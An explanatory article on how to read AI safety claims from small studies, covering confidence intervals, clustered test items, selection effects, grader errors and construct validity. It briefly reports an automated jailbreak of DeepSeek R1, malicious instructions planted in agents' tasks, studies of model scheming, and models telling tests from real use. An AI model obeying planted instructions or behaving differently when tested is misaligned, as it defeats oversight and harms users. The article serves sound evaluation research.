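# Reporting AI safety claims from small studies: headline results, caveats and verdicts

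## What a safety claim is and why small studies are common

A safety claim is a published statement that an AI model, or a safeguard built around one, is safe or unsafe in a stated respect. Most concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Companies cite these claims when they release a model, governments draw on them when they write rules, and newspapers repeat them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts. A safety framework describes how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. They also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Much of the evidence behind safety claims comes from studies with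 a few dozen prompts, a handful of models or three expert graders.

A developer usually makes its claims about a new model in a system card, which reports the developer's tests of the model at release. A risk report is a broader document in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out with those models in September and updates an August risk report that covers all the company's models as of mid-July. Members of the developer's staff who did not write the claims may check them in an internal audit, and people outside the organisation may check them in an external review.

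### The parts of a claim

Suppose a tester sends a language model, Model M, 40 harmful requests, with ten wordings on each of four topics, and M refuses 38. The study's headline result is "M refuses 95% of harmful requests". A headline result is the one number or sentence that a title, an abstract or press coverage puts first. This one involves a subject, a property, a set of test conditions, a measured result, and an inference from the result to the property.

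A safety claim is about a particular version of a model, and product names can hide how many versions there are. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the numbers set during training) but different safeguards. Anthropic also ran some of its biology tests on an earlier snapshot without harmlessness safeguards. A refusal rate measured on one of these versions can't be assumed to hold for the others.

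The property in M's case is a disposition to refuse harmful requests. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) distinguishes a criterion, which a test can measure directly, from a construct, which is too abstract to measure directly. How often M refuses a fixed list of requests is a criterion, and it is an imperfect sign of harmlessness, which is a construct. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports an example that Anthropic gave in November 2026, in which a model that refuses every question about suicide could score well on a refusal test and still fail a user in crisis.

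Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on elicitation (the prompts, tools, settings and effort that testers use to draw out a behaviour), the scoring rule, the threat model (who is assumed to be attacking, and how) and the sampling. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same. If the tester had allowed five attempts at each request, or counted a half-hearted refusal as a failure, M's score might well have been lower.

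The measured result is 38 refusals out of 40. Anyone who reads only "95%" cannot recover the 40.

The remaining part, the inference, is the one most often left unwritten. Kaur lists three things it needs: enough data to tell a signal from noise, test inputs that represent what the model will meet in deployment, and some reason to think that passing reflects a general property rather than familiarity with these particular prompts. M's tester has offered none of them yet. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same gap at companies with far larger budgets. It says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish dangerous-capability test results, often strong ones, but usually do not explain why those results indicate safety. Anthropic has since conceded the general point, writing in the post that Ryan covered that "a safety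 claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an "eval" is a test of a model).

A caveat is a stated limit on a claim's scope (the models, versions, settings, tasks and conditions it is meant to cover) or on the confidence it deserves. For example, "on four topics" would be a caveat to M's headline. A verdict is the judgement that results from checking one claim, for instance after a second team has tried M on new topics.

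A safety claim can lose its conditions when others repeat it. In early 2025, researchers from the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek R1, a new reasoning model from a Chinese start-up. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours, and ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on them, a program that looks for ways past a model's refusals. It succeeded on all 50, so the headline result was a "100% attack success rate". Fortune (2025) reported that the model "failed every single test" and described the material as 50 common jailbreak prompts. This kept the subject and the number but not the conditions, because a program that attacks each of 50 requests is a different test from 50 well-known tricks typed into a chat window.

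Cisco's researchers also went beyond their evidence when they suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised" its safety mechanisms. Their test is good evidence that R1 failed under this attack on these prompts. But it compared finished models without varying how they were trained, so it provides almost no evidence about why R1 failed.

### Descriptive and normative claims

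In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) base their account of safety claims on the difference between descriptive claims, such as "M refused 38 of these 40 requests", and normative ones, such as "M is safe enough to release". They define a frontier AI safety claim as a published statement about how safe or controllable a very capable general-purpose model is, or how far its developer has reduced the risks it poses to society. The statement counts only if it is likely to influence public policy, technical standards or purchasing decisions. They focus on assertions that a model is safe enough, because those justify releases. Safety claims in the wider sense also include unfavorable findings, such as Cisco's about R1, and findings about small research models.

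They sort the claims they have in mind into five types. The examples below are theirs, in plainer words.

| Type of claim | Example | What a reader needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench | Prompts, judging method, scoring rubric, model version |
| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic outputs by 80% | Training set-up, reward model, test pipeline, the model before training |
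| Red-team summary | Outside attackers found no help with weapons of mass destruction above a threshold | Protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, scope of the test set |
| Controllability | Training on written principles yields refusals on 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreak set, the principles, rubric, model version |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, the raters' qualifications, scoring criteria |

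Vishwarupe and colleagues class a claim as normative if the paper's abstract, conclusion or policy implications argue for a deployment decision, or argue that a threshold has been crossed or a safeguard is adequate. This is why the table's top row lists a HarmBench pass rate as normative, even though a refusal rate of 94% is as descriptive as a score on a general-knowledge test. The classification depends on how the writer uses the number, so the same 94% can be descriptive in a results table and normative in the conclusion. The rule is more useful here than the table because it makes readers look for the sentence that uses the number to support such an argument.

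The headline "M refuses 95% of harmful requests" falls between a test result and a safety verdict. It doesn't call M safe, but by changing "refused" to "refuses" and "these requests" to "harmful requests", it generalises far beyond the 40 requests tested. To call M "safe enough", somebody must also decide how much failure is tolerable. Rerunning the test can settle whether M refused 38 requests, but not how much failure to tolerate. Two failures in 40 might be acceptable if the requests were for insults and quite unacceptable if they were for nerve agents.

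Developers sometimes publish the threshold they use to judge a result, which lets readers dispute it. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic would treat the result as notable if the group with the model's help averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. That group averaged 4.3.

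### What "small" can mean

In that trial, only 12 people worked with Mythos Preview, ten with an older model, and six with just the internet. Each had up to 16 hours, and in a group of six, one unusually good or bad protocol noticeably shifts the average. Some human comparison groups are even smaller. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, opens by stating that their AI agents "outperform human researchers" on a problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. There were two human researchers, as The Decoder reported in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The agents scored 0.97 and the humans 0.23 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score, so the result on that task is hardly in doubt, but it is less clear whether the agents would outperform human researchers in general.

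The most familiar kind of small study uses few prompts. Cisco used 50 of HarmBench's 400 behaviours, and M's tester used 40 requests. Even the standard suites that Kaur examined contain only 250 to 2,100 items. That is a large sample for common failures but a very small one for a harm that occurs once in ten thousand requests. Testers can also take too few replies to each prompt, since a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 92.5% of the time, a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched the majority result over 20 replies to the same prompt.

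When tasks take a model hours, an evaluation may contain only two of them. Anthropic's long-form virology evaluation has two tasks, each with a threshold of 0.80 for notable capability. On one, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview scored 0.81, so a difference of 0.02 put them on opposite sides of the threshold.

Some studies also have few graders. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) had four annotators rate answers to 30 prompts per model. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had three chemistry experts rate how much the model would help someone plan a chemical attack, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. Anthropic sensibly reported the split, since an average would not have reflected any of the experts' opinions.

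A study can be large in one respect and small in another. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures misalignment with thousands of questions, but on models of 6.9 billion parameters, well behind the leading ones. Its researchers had a fixed amount of computing power and used it to train several weak models, so that they could try more kinds of training data, rather than fewer models capable of sophisticated misbehaviour. Training runs are expensive enough that such choices are hard to avoid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares just ten models, which it describes as a "small purposive sample", meaning that its researchers picked them to illustrate a pattern rather than to represent all models.

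### Why studies stay small

Money is the obvious reason small studies are common, and it matters most for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the price of one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, at several hundred dollars, and one pass through a related set at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. These tests measure capability rather than safety, but safety tests of agents have the same structure and similar costs. Researchers save money by repeating tests less. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) takes its main results from a single run. It repeats the harmfulness tests five times, but calls repeated runs of the full reasoning tests impractical because the models generate so much text. Trials with people cost even more, and Anthropic says it may omit them for models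 that do not advance the frontier, when it expects that they would not change its risk assessment.

Studies can be small because of time pressure as well as cost. Cisco's whole assessment of R1 cost less than $50, so at the same rate, testing all 400 HarmBench behaviours would have cost under $400. Cisco probably used only 50 prompts because R1 had dominated the headlines for a week and it wanted to comment on the model's security while people were still deciding whether to use it. A quick test was useful then, but it causes problems when people keep citing it as conclusive.

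Restricted access is a particular problem for outside researchers. SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test in Kaur's survey, has a 2,100-item version because commercial providers filter sensitive questions and cap the number of requests. Its makers removed the most sensitive items and kept 300 in each of seven categories, which made the test both smaller and milder. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much testing remains inside the companies that build the models, and Anthropic says that most of its own evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were done in-house. Outsiders who want to repeat such tests often lack the prompts and scoring rules, and Vishwarupe and colleagues want conferences to require their disclosure.

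Finally, people build many of the scenarios by hand. Someone has to invent, write and check every office inbox or shutdown threat used to test an agent. More computing power doesn't reduce that work, and running one scenario a thousand times still gives evidence about only that scenario. The details people choose also affect the results. For *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), researchers planted hazards in agents' tasks, including malicious instructions. The agents lost 3.6% of their passes when an instruction was in the body of an email and 24.3% when it was in a text message. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises studies of "scheming", in which a model strategically pursues ends its developers did not intend. It argues that many of these studies rest on elaborate fictional scenarios that seem designed to encourage the bad behaviour the studies then report.

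## What a percentage from a small study measures

Model M refused 38 of 40 harmful requests, and its tester reported 95%. Readers can use that figure to estimate how often M refuses these 40 requests or how often it refuses harmful requests in general. The best estimate is 95% in both cases, but it is much less certain for harmful requests in general.

### Two quantities behind one score

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a term for each quantity. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of test items, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on all potential items similar to those. For M, an accurate response is a refusal.

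If only these 40 requests matter, the only uncertainty comes from M answering the same request differently each time. The tester can reduce this by sending each request many times. If M always refuses the same 38 and always complies with the same two, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 95%, with no margin of error. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the tester happened to pick these 40 requests. Another 40 might have included five that M complies with, or none, and repeating the same requests can't remove that uncertainty.

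Evan Miller of Anthropic had worked out the arithmetic 15 months earlier. Developers then mostly reported test scores without error bars and put the highest one in bold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed treating the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. The variance of the average score is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + E[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

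where n is the number of questions, Var(x) measures how much the model's expected score differs from question to question, and E[σ²] measures how much its score on the same question varies between attempts. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Differences between questions then account for a third of the variance, and inconsistency for the rest. Asking every question four times halves the variance. Asking every question a million times cuts it by two-thirds, and that is the limit.

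Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between repeated attempts at the same question and how much they vary between questions. NIST gives an example in its summary of AI 800-3, which covers 22 models and three benchmarks. The models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin test, they performed more consistently on each question, but their performance varied more between questions. Repeating questions would therefore improve an estimate of generalized accuracy less on the penguin test than on "Formal Fallacies".

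Benchmark accuracy is the right measure for some purposes, such as checking whether an update has made M worse on the same list of requests. But like most safety claims, "M refuses 95% of harmful requests" is about generalized accuracy, so its margin of error has to account for the choice of requests. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

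### An interval for 38 out of 40

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Miller recommended the standard method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the measured rate. For a proportion p̂ out of n trials, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For M this gives an interval from 88% to 102%, but a refusal rate can't exceed 100%. The method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve. Forty requests are too few for the theorem to apply well when the rate is so close to 100%.

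Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly the standard method does on small tests. They chose true success rates, simulated 80,000 sets of results from tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. In real results from a 20-question test of tool use, some models' standard intervals extended past 100% or shrank to a single point. They agree with Miller that the standard method works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe, which is reasonable because better methods are just as easy to use.

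One of the methods they recommend is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.95 and n = 40, the centre is (0.95 + 0.048)/1.096, or 0.911, and the half-width is 0.076, so the interval runs from about 83% to 99%. Its centre is below 95% because the true rate has more room to be lower than higher, and this shift also keeps the interval from passing 100%. For a simple test like this, Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. It gives nearly the same answer for M.

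### When requests come in groups

Both intervals are valid only if the requests are independent. M was given ten wordings on each of four topics, so its requests are not independent. If M refuses one request for help with a nerve agent, it will probably refuse the other nine, so those nine add little information about how M handles other topics.

Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average:

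$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Suppose that the four topics are a random sample of all harmful topics and that ρ is 0.5. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 40 requests give as much information as 40/5.5, or about 7, independent requests. With that effective sample size, the Wilson lower limit falls from 83% to 59%, so M's 95% is compatible with a model that complies with two harmful requests in five.

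The value 0.5 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) estimated ρ on two capability benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school maths problems in which each template produces many variants with different details. A small maths model had a correlation of about 0.74 between variants of the same template. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and the correlation between tasks from the same project was about 0.04. The table applies these values to M.

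| Correlation within a topic | Design effect | Effective number of requests | Lower limit for M's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 40 | 83% |
| 0.04 (as in the programming tasks) | 1.3 | 30 | 81% |
| 0.5 (assumed) | 5.5 | 7 | 59% |
| 0.74 (as in the maths variants) | 7.7 | 5 | 52% |

Ten wordings of one harmful request seem more like variants of a maths template than like separate tasks from one software project, so the lower rows are probably more accurate for M. But nobody has measured ρ for M, and Qiu warns that a value measured for one model on one benchmark may not hold for another model.

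Qiu also tested the effect of ignoring the grouping. Across repeated draws of 100 maths problems, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

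Miller had already recommended standard errors that account for groups. These were three times as large as the ordinary ones on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. The correction estimates the differences between groups from the test itself, which works poorly when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that it made intervals too narrow on small tests. When Qiu used a similar method, resampling whole groups, on 40 programming tasks from just two projects, the 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time.

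M's tester, with four topics, has the same problem. Qiu borrows ρ from earlier results and uses it to widen the interval, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the grouped maths problems. This worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Jailbreak tests therefore need care, because they often count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works.

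More wordings would barely help M's tester. With ρ at 0.5, 400 requests made up of 100 wordings on each of the four topics would provide only about as much information as 8 independent requests. One request on each of 40 topics would provide as much as 40. If the tester chose the first topics that came to mind rather than picking them at random, even the wider interval understates the uncertainty.

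An agent's score also depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliably each of 22 agent benchmarks ranks the underlying models. The estimates range from 0.15 to 0.84, where 1 means that the ranking would hold up completely with new tasks and scaffolds. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10, because the tests covered so few scaffolds. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks, instead of taking them all from one, would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. However, the benchmarks rank fixed combinations of a model and a scaffold much more reliably, at 0.94 or above, so a claim about one particular agent may not need such a broad range of tests.

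### No failures in 40

Suppose M had refused all 40 requests. The standard method would give a margin of error of zero, as if M could never fail. But if M's true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is 5% when p is 7.2%. A perfect score on 40 requests therefore rules out only failure rates above about 7%, at the usual 95% level. This one-sided limit suits a reader who only wants to know how high the failure rate could be. The exact two-sided interval, which puts 2.5% in each tail, has an upper limit of 8.8%.

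The one-sided limit is approximately 3/n. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent requests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A perfect score on the largest suite in Kaur's survey, with 2,100 items, would still be compatible with a failure rate of one in 700. If M's requests are correlated as before, with an effective sample of about 7, even a failure rate of 34% is compatible with a perfect score.

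Small samples are much more informative when failures are common. Cisco's attack on DeepSeek R1 succeeded on all 50 behaviours in a random sample from HarmBench's 400, so by the same calculation it would very probably succeed on at least 94% of the full set. This test is also unusual because anyone can look up the full population, whereas for most safety tests nobody can list it or say how the items were drawn from it.

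### Choosing the best of many results

These intervals are valid when the tester would have reported the result whatever it was. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which refuses 90% of harmful requests. The developer tests each version on 40 independent requests and reports the best score. A single version has a 22% chance of refusing 38 or more, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 92%. The developer can then truthfully report 95% for a version that is no better than the others. Similarly, a researcher who tries many attack prompts and reports the most alarming result can overstate the danger. In both cases, the simplest remedy is to test the chosen version or prompt again on new requests and report that score.

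The risk of mistaking noise for a real difference grows when software chooses between models. Qiu points out that automated research systems test many candidate models on small subsets of a benchmark and act on the differences. With 100 maths problems from ten templates, a 10-point difference between two candidates can be due entirely to chance.

Leaderboards also single out winners, usually by average score. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined ten public leaderboards for language, vision, video, speech, tables and forecasting. For the leading models on each (20 in most cases), Oh compared every pair and asked whether the model with the better average passed three tests:

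- The gap is more than a fifth as large as the typical variation in the gap from task to task.
- The model wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Reversing the ranking would require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if the winner fails any of these. Overall, slightly more than half of the comparisons were fragile. The share ranged from 39% on a version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 75% on a set of forecasts.

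That overall figure depends on the mix of leaderboards. On the two language-model leaderboards, 39% and 44% of comparisons were fragile, and the forecasting and table-based ones, which supply five of the ten entries, raise the average. A comparison counts as fragile if it fails one test out of three, which is a low bar, and Oh doesn't treat fragility as disproof. All ten leaderboards measure capability, so the exact rates may not hold for safety tests. A more useful finding for small studies is that the fragility rate on MMLU was about the same whether Oh used seven subjects or all 57, so adding more subjects of the same kind did not make the rankings less fragile. Oh recommends writing "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all the evidence shows.

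### Why small studies exaggerate

Researchers often treat an effect as real only if it is statistically significant, which usually means a result at least that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. In a small study, only a large estimate can pass that test, so if the true effect is modest, the estimates that pass are mostly too high.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a type M (magnitude) error. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio depends on the study's power, which is its chance of giving a significant result. At 80% power, the usual target in medicine, the ratio is only 1.12.

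Their main example is a study reporting that attractive parents have more daughters. Among the most attractive parents, 56% of first children were girls, against 48% for the others. The standard error of that 8-point difference was 3.3 points, so only a difference of about 6.5 points or more could be statistically significant. But earlier research on births suggested that the true difference was well under one point. Even if it were a full point, significant estimates would be eight times too large on average, and 19% would be in the wrong direction. The study had 2,972 participants, which is a lot for most purposes but far too few to measure an effect this small.

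The same calculation works for a safety test. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the share of harmful requests that a model complies with from 20% to 15%, and a tester tries 40 independent requests with the safeguard and another 40 without it. The standard error of the difference is about 8.5 points, so the measured difference must be about 17 points to be significant, more than three times the true effect. The study has only a 9% chance of getting a significant result. Significant results will exaggerate the size of the effect about fourfold on average, and about 6% of them will wrongly suggest that the safeguard increases compliance.

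Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure argue in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* (2026) that the exaggeration ratio overstates the harm done by selecting significant results. The ratio ignores the sign of each estimate, so in a noisy study it is above 1 even without any selection. In one of their examples, with 10% power, the ratio is about 3.5 among significant results and 1.4 among all results. They prefer to average the significant estimates with their signs, so that errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The table shows both measures from their simulations of a medium-sized effect.

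| Power of the study | Exaggeration ratio | Average with signs, relative to the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.74 | 2.86 |
| 30% | 1.88 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

Their criticism matters mainly for very weak studies, and even there significant results are on average almost three times too large. This exaggeration comes from selecting for significance, so small studies are noisy but not biased in this way if researchers publish every result and readers pay attention to all of them.

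### Errors by automated graders

Most tests are too long for people to grade by hand, so testers use answer keys or a second model that classifies each reply as a refusal or not. Suppose a model actually refuses 90% of requests, and the grader labels every refusal correctly but also labels half of the harmful replies as refusals. The model's expected score is then 95%. Testing more requests would narrow the confidence interval around 95% without correcting the grader's error.

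For rare harms, false alarms are the bigger problem. If a model fails once in 1,000 requests and the grader wrongly flags 2% of its good replies, the measured failure rate will be about 2.1%, or 21 times the true rate. Checking a random sample of grades by hand would reveal either problem if the sample includes enough replies of both kinds.

Some well-known benchmarks contain grading errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to a separate NIST draft on running automated tests, describes wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. An agent that solved a task and was rightly confident about it could still be marked as failing, which made it look overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified grading, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own success. Oh also notes that correcting errors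 in MMLU changed the ranking of models. Both cases involve faulty benchmark items or answer keys, so they give little idea of how often a model used as a grader misjudges a refusal.

No confidence interval accounts for the possibility that a test measures the wrong thing. If M refused 3,800 of 4,000 independent requests, with perfect grading, the Wilson interval would run from 94.3% to 95.6%. That would be a very good estimate of how often M refuses requests of that kind, but it wouldn't show whether M helps someone who splits a harmful project into a series of harmless-looking questions.

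## How a test score comes to be read as a property of a model

Suppose a newspaper shortens "M refuses 95% of harmful requests" to "AI refuses harmful requests". No confidence interval could justify the shorter claim, because that claim covers settings and models that the tester never tried. Stanford HAI suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. On this view, validity depends on the claim as well as the test. An arithmetic test can support "this model works as a calculator" without supporting "this model is intelligent".

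### How a claim widens

The table takes M's result through five claims. Each claim needs its own premise as well as all the premises above it.

| Claim | Extra premise | Evidence that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| M refused 38 of these 40 requests | The grading was correct | The replies themselves |
| M refuses about 95% of requests like these | The 40 are a fair sample of a defined kind of request | A random draw from a list that covers the kind |
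| M refuses harmful requests in any setting | The setting makes little difference | Repeat tests with other languages, longer conversations, tools and determined attackers |
| Current models refuse harmful requests | M is typical of current models | The same tests on models from many developers |
| AI refuses harmful requests | The result will outlast today's models | Similar results over several generations of models, or a good explanation of why they should persist |

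Evidence for one premise gives little support to the others. Four thousand well-chosen requests would support the second premise but not the third. The doubts also add up. If each of the last four premises had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41%.

M's tester has weak evidence for the second claim, because ten wordings on each of four topics are not a fair sample of harmful requests. The evidence for the third claim is weaker still, because M's tester tried only one setting. In the study that planted malicious instructions in agents' tasks, moving the instruction from an email to a text message changed the results a great deal. The fourth claim is also in doubt, because Cisco's attack on DeepSeek R1 succeeded on all 50 prompts.

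Wider claims also tend to be shorter. Going from the second claim to the last means deleting "about 95%", "like these" and the name of the model. A writer trying to fit a title on one line can widen the claim by several steps without noticing.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

A claim about M can also easily broaden from "refuses harmful requests" to "is harmless", which the tester never measured. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the quality the test is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly.

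Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions concerned ideas with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

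Researchers also often chose test items poorly. In 12.3% of cases, they took all their items from whatever datasets were easy to get, and in another 27.0% they took some that way. Items chosen for convenience can share a quirk. For example, AIME, an American mathematics exam, bans calculators, so its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score would therefore be a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

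Bean and colleagues examine one popular benchmark, GSM8K, which consists of school maths word problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school maths. But the problems also require reading comprehension, and models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the old ones were in their training data. The claim that a GSM8K score measures "logical reasoning" needs more evidence than the claim that it measures school maths.

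The review's percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, including many of the tests in system cards. Those tests could be better or worse than the ones it covers.

Comparing a test with others can help show what it measures, because two tests of the same thing should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which were for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, then calculated how well the rankings agreed, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Rankings on capability benchmarks for the same concept mostly agreed. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, agreement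 was often close to zero or negative, so M could plausibly come near the top on one refusal test and near the bottom on another.

Two benchmarks were also more likely to agree if they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a model. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. Rankings on a multiple-choice refusal test were closer to those on other multiple-choice tests than to those on refusal tests with free answers.

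The bias test BBQ shows how this can mislead. In one item, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers report for a new commercial model, and an improvement in it may just mean that the model reasons better.

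Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made. "Bias" may cover several behaviours that have little to do with each other, so two good tests of it could disagree. Even then, a headline that says "bias" would still overstate the result, because it would be based on a test of only one part of bias.

*Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that aren't meaningfully comparable. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working each time. A tester who allows one attempt per request will report a success rate of about 10%, while a tester who allows ten independent attempts and needs only one to work will report about 65% for the same model.

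### From a score to "safe"

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it lacks some dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. A test score supports this argument only if the test measures that ability, the testers drew out everything the model could do, and the score is below the level where danger begins. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and found little support for the claims that testers had drawn out the models' full abilities or that the scores were below the danger level.

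OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed it just short of its threshold for high risk, and didn't say what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice biology tests, but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds for concern about biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant. But Google DeepMind's models scored low enough on cyberattack tests to suggest that they were not dangerous, even though the company gave no threshold.

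Poor elicitation is a particular problem in safety tests because it makes a model look safer. Meta reported low scores on some cyberattack tests, and when other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks the model still lacked dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta's conclusion was probably true, but its tests gave no good reason to believe it. On Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

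One commenter on the post defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require the long memory or continual learning that real work does, so a model can do very well on them and still be of little use to an attacker. This reasonably explains why a high score might not mean danger. But a high score still isn't evidence of safety, so a company that relies on this argument needs other evidence that its model is safe.

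Anthropic's 2026 system cards give numerical thresholds, such as the 1.8 critical failures in the virus trial. Such a threshold helps outsiders only if they also know why the company chose it.

### From one model to "AI"

The last steps in the table, from one model to "AI", are common in published research. In *Frontier Lag* (2026, revised in September), Gringras and Salahshoor audited papers that test language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 that matched their keywords. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on such a task and reported a numerical result. They used a DeepSeek model to read all the titles and abstracts, plus the full text of the 4,766 papers for which they could get it.

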